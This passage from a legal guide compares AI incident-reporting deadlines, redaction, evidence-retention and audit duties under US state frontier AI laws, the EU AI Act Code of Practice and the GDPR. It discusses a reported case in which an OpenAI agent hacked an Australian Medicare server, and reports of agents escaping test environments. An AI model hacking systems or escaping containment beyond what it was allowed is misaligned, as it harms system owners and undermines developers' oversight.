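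In the two cases of theft, whether the GDPR treats the incident as a personal data breach depends on what the company has documented about its model. If the company has conceded that the model may contain personal data, it should treat stolen weights as a likely personal data breach. It may then have 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, less than the five days it has under the Code.

### Deadlines and recipients

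| Law | Event | Deadline | Clock starts when the company | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three state laws | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovers the incident | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | Other critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Learns of the incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
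| Illinois SB 315 | Other critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Learns of the incident | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
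| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above | As above |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Becomes aware of the breach | Data protection authority |
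| GDPR | Personal data breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | Becomes aware of the breach | The people affected, as well as the authority |

A provider that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the AI Act.

Under the GDPR, the controller of the data must give notice of a breach. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. EU guidance treats a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller can first investigate briefly, but it cannot wait until it knows everything about the incident.

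Suppose the San Francisco company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its agent caused the death in Lyon. If other patients are still in danger, it must alert an authority by 9 a.m. on 2 March. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on 4 March. It must report the death to the AI Office by 11 March, or by 3 March if the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Its report to California is due by 16 March. The hospital must send the GDPR notification itself within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.

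### What the first and later reports must contain

California requires the least information in an incident report. The report must state the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. It must also include a short description in plain language. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to.

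Under the Code, the first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. The company must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

By then the company must have analysed the root cause. The analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The company must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses.

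A GDPR notification describes the nature of the breach, including, where possible, the kinds of people and records involved and their approximate numbers. It also gives a contact point, the likely consequences and the measures the company has taken or plans to take. The company can provide this information in stages. If it misses the 72-hour deadline, it must explain why. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

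### The Medicare portal case

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password, by sending them through the server's public interface. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

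*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or login details.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

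According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI planned to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation. It has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

#### Which reports the core laws would have required

Suppose all the core laws had been in force and had covered the server, its data and the people concerned.

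The state laws would probably not have required an incident report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Any loss of control over the agent would count only if it caused death or injury. The remaining ground for a report is deception of the developer, and nothing in the published account shows that the agent deceived OpenAI. The case might still have belonged in the summary of internal-use risks that OpenAI sends to California.

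Under the Code, the closest category is a serious cybersecurity breach. An agent running its own instructions on a government server may well qualify, although OpenAI could argue that the breach was not "serious" because the agent took no patient records and did not disrupt the service. If it was serious, the first report would have been due by 17 August, five days after the latest date OpenAI could have become aware of it. The email to Services Australia came 24 days after that.

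If OpenAI's review was right that the agent accessed no personal data, the GDPR would not have required a notification. If the agent had copied patient records, Services Australia would have had to notify the supervisory authority, because it was responsible for the data and the server. Its 72-hour deadline would probably have run from 15 September, when it confirmed the weakness. OpenAI would have been holding health data without an obvious lawful basis.

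Of these rules, only the Code would plausibly have made OpenAI report the attack, and the report would have gone to the AI Office. None of the core laws requires a developer to warn the owner of a system that its agent has attacked. This is a significant gap, because Services Australia could not fix a weakness it did not know about. The AI Office could pass on a warning, but requiring the developer to tell the owner directly would be faster.

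Shorter deadlines would also have solved only part of the problem. Of the 83 days between the attack and the email, 54 had passed by 12 August. Deadlines that run from discovery do not speed up detection, so other duties have to, such as the Code's requirement to have methods for identifying serious incidents.

Under both the GDPR and the Code, a company should report what it knows and add the rest later, though OpenAI's wish to finish investigating first is understandable because early findings are often wrong. Both also name the authority that must receive the report, so the company would not have to rely on a public inbox that staff check once a day.

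### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters report of 4 December that cites Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission therefore now faces the practical question of whether the AI Act covers unreleased agents.

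The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

That exemption, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent that attacks a live government server is clearly acting in the real world, which favours the Commission. But the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. A training run that went wrong does not fit that definition well.

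The Commission's argument would be easier to make if the agent ran on a model already on the market, while the companies would have a more serious defence if the model was unreleased. Until this is settled, a developer would be wise to report such an incident to the AI Office and reserve its legal position.

### One factual record for several reports

The reports apply different legal tests but describe the same events, so a developer can keep one factual record of an incident and draw each report from it. The table shows what the record should contain, with entries based on the Medicare case.

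| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When the event began and ended, when staff discovered it and whom they told | Attack began at about 18:00 UTC on 18 June; staff had documented it by 12 August; email to the agency at 16:42 UTC on 9 September |
| Systems | The model, its version, safeguards and tools, and any outside systems it reached | Internal agent without the usual safeguards; Medicare statistics server |
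| Data affected | Types of data, approximate numbers of people and records, and what happened to the data | Program files, settings and a list of files; no evidence of access to personal information |
| Cause | How it happened, with confirmed facts separate from suspicions | Confirmed: the public interface let the agent run instructions without a password. To investigate: why the agent's controls did not stop it |
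| Correction | What each organisation has done, and what remains | Agency tests and secures the server; developer restricts the agent's internet access |

The last entry is partly invented, to show that the record should cover corrections by both the developer and the affected organisation.

Using one time zone prevents date errors. Bot Mutiny gives the delay in the Medicare case as 84 days, counting from 18 June to 10 September. But the attack began on 18 June American time, and OpenAI sent the email on 10 September Australian time. The delay was 83 days in either country. A one-day error matters little over three months, but it matters a lot when a report is due within 24 or 72 hours.

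Chatzitheodorou's *Four clocks, one incident* discusses healthcare software, for which one incident can trigger four EU reporting deadlines. It warns that the first filing may become the official record against which authorities and customers judge every later statement. A developer should therefore mark each fact as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and give the record a new version number whenever a fact changes, so that it can find every report that contains the old version.

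Some material should stay out of the shared record or go to only one authority:

- The legal classification. The reasons an event is a critical safety incident are irrelevant to whether it is a personal data breach.
- The assessment of risk. As with impact assessments, each law counts different harms.
- Details of a weakness that nobody has fixed. The owner of the system needs them immediately. Other recipients can usually manage with a general description.
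- Personal data. The AI Office may need to know that an agent copied health records, but not whose they were.
- A customer's confidential information. If the developer was working for the hospital in Lyon, it should tell the hospital what happened and check its contract before it shares the hospital's data with anyone else.

### The common breach template

Each national data protection authority in the EU has had its own way of collecting breach notifications. On 10 June 2026, the EDPB announced a common template. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance*, the template should make notifications easier to complete, particularly for small organisations without data protection specialists.

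National authorities will mainly offer the EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* as an online tool. The template includes ready-made answers, guidance for individual questions, and rules that show some questions only when they are relevant. The consultation closed on 5 August. The EDPB said it would decide afterwards when authorities should start using the template, so developers should check which form their own authority currently accepts.

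A frontier developer could use the template to organise the "data affected" part of its factual record. The developer would still need to add the model's version and outputs, and any failed safeguards, because the template covers the GDPR's requirements but not the Code's.

### What the GDPR reform would change

The proposed GDPR reform, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would make larger changes to breach reporting. Under the European Commission's proposal, a company would have to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to result in a *high* risk to people, and it would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

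The member states' draft of June 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps both changes and would also have the EDPB publish lists of circumstances that are, and are not, likely to create a high risk. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the position the member states agreed in October would still lengthen deadlines and change which breaches companies must report.

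Suppose a fault exposes the email addresses of 200 chatbot users. Today the company would probably notify the authority, because criminals could use the addresses for phishing. Under the reform, it might only have to record the breach internally. If the fault exposed the users' conversations about their health, the company would have to notify the authority under either rule.

SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection bodies support the higher threshold and the longer deadline, which they think would reduce paperwork without weakening protection. That is persuasive for misdirected emails and similar errors, but less so for faults in new AI products. A company has to judge the risk when it knows least about the fault, and an authority that is never told about small leaks cannot notice that several developers have the same problem. The EDPB's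 lists could reduce this risk if they covered AI products specifically.

New York and Illinois would still require frontier developers to report incidents within 72 hours, so the longer deadline would also make the European breach notification due a day after those reports.

#### A single place to report

The Commission also proposed a single EU website for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it cited a survey in which 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% had to notify five. It estimated that 160,000 organisations would together save about €41.5 million a year. That is only about €260 each, although the estimate covers just one of the laws involved.

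Several member states rejected the idea, arguing that the system would be complex and could endanger national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Their security concern is reasonable, because a central collection of reports about unfixed weaknesses would be an attractive target.

The Council's October position replaces the single website with an entry point in each country (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). ENISA would run only an information site to help companies find the right entry point. The June draft allows up to 30 months after the law enters into force before companies have to use the national entry points. Until then, they would notify their data protection authority directly.

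#### Whether AI Act incidents would be included

Neither version includes serious incidents under the AI Act. Both cover the GDPR and four other laws, which deal with cybersecurity, financial firms, critical services and electronic identification. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* mentions plans to add other sectors, such as electricity and aviation, but not AI.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE has asked for the AI Act to be added. Its *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) also calls for one reporting template and more consistent deadlines. Adding the AI Act would save developers some work when an incident is also a personal data breach, but less if each authority kept its own questions. The Commission confirms in its presentation that its proposal would not change the substance of the reporting requirements.

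A developer whose chatbot exposed users' health conversations would therefore still have to notify a data protection authority and report separately to the AI Office. Lawmakers could add the AI Act during the negotiations or through a later amendment.

The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position on the reform and has received more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Parliament is likely to decide in February 2027. For now, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply.

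## Publication, redaction, retention and audit

Developers send incident reports to a few officials and publish transparency reports for anyone to read. When the same information belongs in both a confidential and a public document, they often need to write two versions, because details that help a regulator can also help an attacker.

Suppose the San Francisco company's testers find a way of wording requests that gets past the model's biological safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts. In the Model Report, the company should tell the AI Office how the method works and what it has done about it. In the public transparency report, it might say only that one method got past the biological safeguards in 3% of attempts and that it has since added a second check. The AI Office needs the full account to judge the safeguards, but publishing it would be unsafe.

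### Who can read each document

In the table, "public version" means the reader gets only what the company has published. The last column covers the independent auditor that Illinois will require from 2028. "If needed" means the auditor can see the document if the audit reasonably requires it.

| Document | Public | Regulator | Downstream developer | Affected person | Illinois auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
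| Safety framework and transparency report under state law | Yes, with redactions | Public version | Public version | Public version | Unredacted |
| Safety framework and Model Report under the Code | Summary, in some cases | AI Office | Public version, if any | Public version, if any | If needed |
| Summary of risks from internal use | No | State agency | No | No | If needed |
| Model Documentation Form | No | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Some fields | No | If needed |
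| EU training data summary and AB 2013 disclosure | Yes | Public version | Public version | Public version | Public version |
| GDPR notices | Usually | Data protection authority | Public version | Yes | Public version |
| Record of processing, DPIA and legitimate interests assessment | No | Data protection authority, on request | No | No | Unlikely |
| California privacy risk assessment | No | Summary information; full report on request | No | No | Unlikely |
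| FRIA | Summary, for some public bodies | Market surveillance authority | If the customer shares it | No | No |
| Safety incident report | No | State agencies or AI Office | No | No | If needed |
| Data breach notification | No | Data protection authority | If it is the controller | Separate notice if the risk is high | Unlikely |
| Illinois audit report | Yes, with redactions | Public version | Public version | Public version | Writes it |

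The teacher in Porto can read very little of this documentation. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her request a copy of her personal data but does not entitle her to the company's DPIA.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of models used internally. Legislators dropped the publication requirement while debating the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), this was one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

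Illinois also requires large frontier developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily.

### What developers can leave out

*California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Illinois copies these rules.

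An acceptable note explaining a redaction might read, "We removed two sentences that describe the method, because they would help people get past our safeguards." The word "confidential" alone would not be enough. Embarrassment is not a ground for redaction, so a developer could not remove a poor test result merely because customers might dislike it.

The grounds for redaction leave some gaps. Martinez points out on the *American University Business Law Review* website that developers often use other companies' confidential information under non-disclosure agreements, and that the redaction clause covers only published documents. The clause also refers to the developer's own trade secrets, and neither a supplier contract nor the GDPR is a "federal or state law". These gaps should rarely cause trouble in a transparency report, which the developer can write in general terms. They matter more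 for a safety framework, which the developer must publish as a whole.

California does not routinely receive the unredacted text, so the Attorney General would probably have to investigate to find out whether a redaction was justified.

Under the Code of Practice, signatories give the AI Office the full text of their frameworks and Model Reports, but they publish summaries only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the company's safeguards. The company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, which leaves it considerable room to publish nothing.

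#### Confidentiality in the EU

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to treat the documentation they obtain from model providers, including trade secrets, as confidential under Article 78 (European Commission, *Article 53*). Article 78 binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*).

Regulators can share confidential documents with other authorities. Article 78 allows authorities to keep exchanging information. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. In California, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services can pass critical safety incident reports to the federal government, although journalists cannot obtain them under the Public Records Act.

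These rules also bind the authorities, not the company, so a US regulator or court with the necessary powers could ask for the company's copy of a Model Report.

### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they make public. Researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, on how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it.

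*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and most of the large frontier developers scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

The fall in scores overstates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The scores also predate SB 53 and AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, so they are best read as a baseline for what companies published when the law gave them more choice.

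The new laws address the gaps unevenly. The EU summary and AB 2013 require developers to disclose some information about training data. Developers report computing power in the Model Documentation Form, which the public cannot see. None of the core laws requires a developer to publish general statistics on how people use its model. A company could therefore comply with all of these laws and still get a low score.

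### How long developers must keep evidence

| Source of the rule | What the company keeps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the Model Documentation Form | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| Code, safety chapter | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| Code, safety chapter | Documentation of serious incidents | At least 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later |
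| SB 53 and SB 315 | Unredacted version of anything redacted | 5 years |
| SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| California privacy regulations | Risk assessments | While the processing continues, or 5 years after the assessment, whichever is later |
| GDPR | Records and assessments | No fixed period, but the company must be able to show compliance |
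| GDPR | Personal data | No longer than necessary |

The Code's rules on documenting evaluations are in Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter and apply only to models with systemic risk. They are easy to miss because the chapter on documentation, the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, does not include them.

Illinois' wording is ambiguous. If "a frontier model" means any of the developer's frontier models, a company that always has one on the market could never discard an audit report.

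#### Evaluation logs made from user conversations

The last row of the table appears to conflict with the others. Suppose the company tests its new model on 20,000 real conversations to see whether it gives dangerous advice about medicines. One contains the teacher's question about the side effects of her cancer treatment. The model reaches the EU market in January 2027, so the company must keep its documentation of the evaluation until at least January 2037. But Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows it to keep data that identify the teacher only for as long as it needs them.

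The company cannot rely on a legal obligation to justify keeping the conversations for ten years. Under the GDPR, that legal basis covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so the American retention rules do not qualify. The ten-year period in the Code does not qualify either, because companies commit to it voluntarily. The company would have to rely on its legitimate interests and show that it needed to keep the conversations themselves.

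The company usually does not need to keep evaluation conversations for the full retention period, because the Code calls for a detailed description of the evaluation and its results, not a copy of every conversation. The company can keep its selection method, the model version, the settings, the grading instructions and the overall scores, none of which needs to identify anyone.

Deleting the conversations conflicts with the need for audit if someone later questions the grading. For example, if the AI Office doubts in 2031 that the company's automatic grader recognised dangerous advice, nobody can grade the deleted conversations again.

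As a compromise, the company could check the grader before deleting the logs by asking doctors to grade 200 conversations chosen at random. If the grader agrees with them on 190, its agreement rate across all 20,000 is probably between 91% and 97%. The company could then delete the full logs after a year and keep the 200 with identifying details removed. It would need to remove more than names, since a rare illness and the name of a small town can together identify someone.

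The company should take the same care with the Model Report, which must include random samples of inputs and outputs. Otherwise it could send the teacher's question to the AI Office and keep a copy for ten years.

### False or misleading statements

The more documents a company writes, the more chances it has to contradict itself. Four laws deal with this differently.

| Law | Statements covered | Effect of good faith | Consequence |
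|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | No violation if the statement was also reasonable | Up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers |
| AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission on request | No fine without intent or negligence | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
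| GDPR | Notices that misinform people about the use of their data | No fine without intent or negligence | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Not a defence | Usually an order, with penalties for breaking it |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 53's good-faith exception among the bill's late amendments. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

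An accurate sentence in one document can show that a sentence in another is false. Suppose the company's privacy notice says, "We delete your conversations after 30 days," but its evaluation team keeps the 20,000 conversations for much longer and describes them accurately in the Model Report. A data protection authority could use that description as evidence that the notice misled people in Europe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could use it to support a claim that the company deceived American users. SB 53 would probably not apply, because the false statement is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

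Safety claims can fail in the same way. If the company writes in its transparency report that its safeguards "reliably block" requests about biological weapons, but records in its confidential report the method that bypasses them in 3% of attempts, it will be harder for the company to argue that it wrote the transparency report in good faith.

A company may want to keep its lawyers' frank advice from regulators. *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, by Madden, discusses legal privilege as a possible exception when the AI Office requests documents. Privilege would do little to protect the test results themselves.

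#### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now asking for several of these types of document at once. On 14 October 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and help it gather evidence before possible litigation. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was over 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

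On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies have also received such demands.

The combination of documents is important because investigators can use marketing materials and privacy policies to establish what a company told the public, and records of incidents and safeguards to establish what it knew. The FTC took a similar approach in an earlier demand to OpenAI. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* lists requests for the company's public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy, and its disclosures about their risks.

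The investigation has not established that either company broke the law, but it shows that a developer cannot assume only the intended reader will see a document. Investigators could read an incident file written for engineers, or a risk summary written for California's emergency office, alongside the company's advertising.

On the same day as the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer law, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Neither case depends on the thresholds in the frontier AI laws, so a developer whose models fall below 10^26 operations could face a similar claim.

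A company's statements to investors can also be compared with its other disclosures. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. Securities law also penalizes companies that mislead investors, and a company that describes a risk frankly to investors will find it hard to defend a more reassuring account elsewhere.

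A company that receives such a demand must normally suspend routine deletion of relevant material, which may include user conversations that it had planned to delete under the GDPR. It should separate those records, limit access to them and delete them once it no longer has to keep them for the demand. Article 48 of the GDPR restricts the disclosure of personal data to foreign authorities, so the company should either remove Europeans' personal data before handing over the logs or get advice on whether it can disclose that data.

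### Illinois' annual audit

Most of these documents rely on the developer's own account. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. California considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement from SB 53, so Illinois is the first state to require them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York.

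Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The law does not set up a licensing scheme for auditors.

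The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor must report on:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority they need
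- the people who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the information reviewed.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that does not have an audit faces the same penalties as one that violates its framework.

#### What the auditor checks

The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks, redactions and misleading statements. For example, if a developer promised outside experts four weeks to test each model, the auditor can check the contracts and test dates, and should report a deviation if the experts had only two weeks.

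The act does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether it is safe. A developer could set its danger threshold far too high, follow its framework fully and receive a clean report. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents because that duty is in Section 15. The auditor would still see some of the developer's incident handling, since the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

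Illinois officials have less access than the auditor. The developer sends them the redacted report, and the act says they can see the report on request "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. It would be simpler to give officials the full report in confidence, as the Code does with Model Reports.

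Timing is another weakness. Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the act sets no date for finishing the audit. The framework requirement begins on the same day as the audit requirement, so an auditor who starts early in 2028 will have little conduct under Illinois law to examine.

The audit is still worth having because it gives an outsider the right to compare the company's promises with its records. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to strengthen its own system for evaluating frontier AI. An audit like Illinois's would meet part of that need, but someone would still have to test the models.

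### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies gave outside evaluators unusually close access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared the six to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

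OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months can notice things that an annual auditor might miss. If staff routinely ignored warnings from a monitoring system, an evaluator with an employee's access might see it happen, while an auditor might find only a written policy requiring staff to respond. Embedded evaluators can also study the models themselves, which Illinois does not ask its auditors to do.

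The Illinois audit has the advantage of being compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms, and neither SB 53 nor SB 315 requires them to continue those evaluations. Even if a developer dislikes its auditor's findings, Illinois law requires it to publish them within 30 days, apart from permitted redactions.

A separate auditor would be safer than an embedded evaluator for the Illinois audit, even though the evaluator already knows the company. If a developer's framework relies on METR's evaluations, for example, METR would be auditing a process that includes its own work.

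Regulators may also seek evidence from evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR as well. A regulator could learn a great deal from evaluators with such close access, but companies may offer less access if they expect evaluators' notes to be used as evidence against them. Access would depend less on companies' goodwill if evaluators had a legal right to it, like the one Illinois gives its auditors.

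## When the law lets one document count for another

A developer that must write, store and sometimes pay for an audit of all these documents will want to know when one of them can replace another. The answer is seldom. A few clauses give a document some effect beyond its original purpose, in one of three degrees:

- **Accepted as compliance.** The company has met the second requirement and need not write anything more.
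- **Built upon.** The company can start from the existing document but must add whatever is missing.
- **Useful as evidence.** The document may help to persuade a regulator, but the company's duty stays the same.

| Provision | Degree | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, system cards | Accepted | The card must contain the information that the law requires in a transparency report |
| SB 53, federal incident rules | Accepted, once California designates a federal rule | The rule must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's |
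| California privacy regulations, assessments written for another purpose | Accepted if complete, otherwise built upon | The assessment must contain everything California requires, or the business must add it |
| AI Act, Article 27(2), earlier FRIAs and providers' assessments | Accepted | Only "in similar cases", and the deployer must update anything out of date |
| AI Act, Article 27(4), DPIAs | Built upon | The FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA |
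| AI Act, Articles 53(4) and 55(2), Code of Practice | Evidence | Providers "may rely on" the Code to show compliance, but get no presumption of conformity |
| GDPR, Article 24(3), approved codes of conduct and certifications | Evidence | Only "an element by which to demonstrate compliance" |

### What California accepts

Under SB 53, a developer that publishes the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, is "deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish a transparency report. The larger document must still meet the report's content and timing requirements. Even a 200-page card would fall short if it gave no way to contact the developer or if the developer posted it a week after release. This clause does not cover the safety framework.

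The larger document does not have to be written for California. If the San Francisco company publishes a summary of its Model Report for the EU, it could add the fields California requires and use that summary for both. The Code of Practice has no equivalent clause allowing a developer to use a document written for a US state.

SB 53's other route covers incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California. A developer that declares to the office that it intends to use this route counts as complying with California's incident reporting rules to the extent that it complies with the federal ones.

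A developer that takes this route can face a shorter deadline under California law. Suppose California designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and the San Francisco company opted in. If the company reported an incident after five days, it would violate California law as well as the federal rule, even though California normally allows 15 days. For now the route is mostly theoretical, because Congress has not passed a law on critical safety incidents.

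Of these laws, California's privacy regulations allow the most reuse. A business can use a risk assessment it prepared for another purpose if it adds anything California requires that the assessment lacks. The company's DPIA for training on conversations is an obvious candidate, once it includes the benefits, the figures for Californians and the names of those who approved the plan. The company must still update the assessment on California's schedule and report to the state's privacy agency.

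### How a FRIA builds on a DPIA

Under Article 27(4) of the AI Act, a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) complements a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that already meets some of the FRIA requirements. The organisation does not have to repeat the shared parts, but it still has to write the rest of the FRIA and notify the market surveillance authority.

The most useful DPIA for the hospital in Lyon is its own, which covers using patient records to rank emergency cases. It may already describe the system, the patients and some of the risks. The developer's DPIA on training would help much less, because it covers different people and a different activity.

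Article 27(2) also lets a deployer, in similar cases, rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment that the system's provider has already carried out. If the hospital group installed the same system in a second emergency department with similar patients and staffing, it might be able to reuse the first FRIA, but reusing it in a children's hospital would be harder to justify.

### What following the Code of Practice proves

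A provider can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, but the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory followed the Code and still broke the Act, although it would presumably have to explain what the Code had missed.

Signing the Code still helps a provider, because one that does not follow it has to design and defend its own method of showing compliance. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take into account commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. A harmonised European standard would protect providers more, because under the Act a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

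### Whether safety documents can satisfy the GDPR

No provision in the core laws lets a frontier safety document satisfy the GDPR, or a GDPR document satisfy a frontier safety duty. A company cannot submit its Model Report instead of a DPIA, or publish its DPIA instead of a safety framework. The closest link is Article 27(4) of the EU AI Act, which connects the FRIA to the DPIA, but a frontier developer will rarely write a FRIA.

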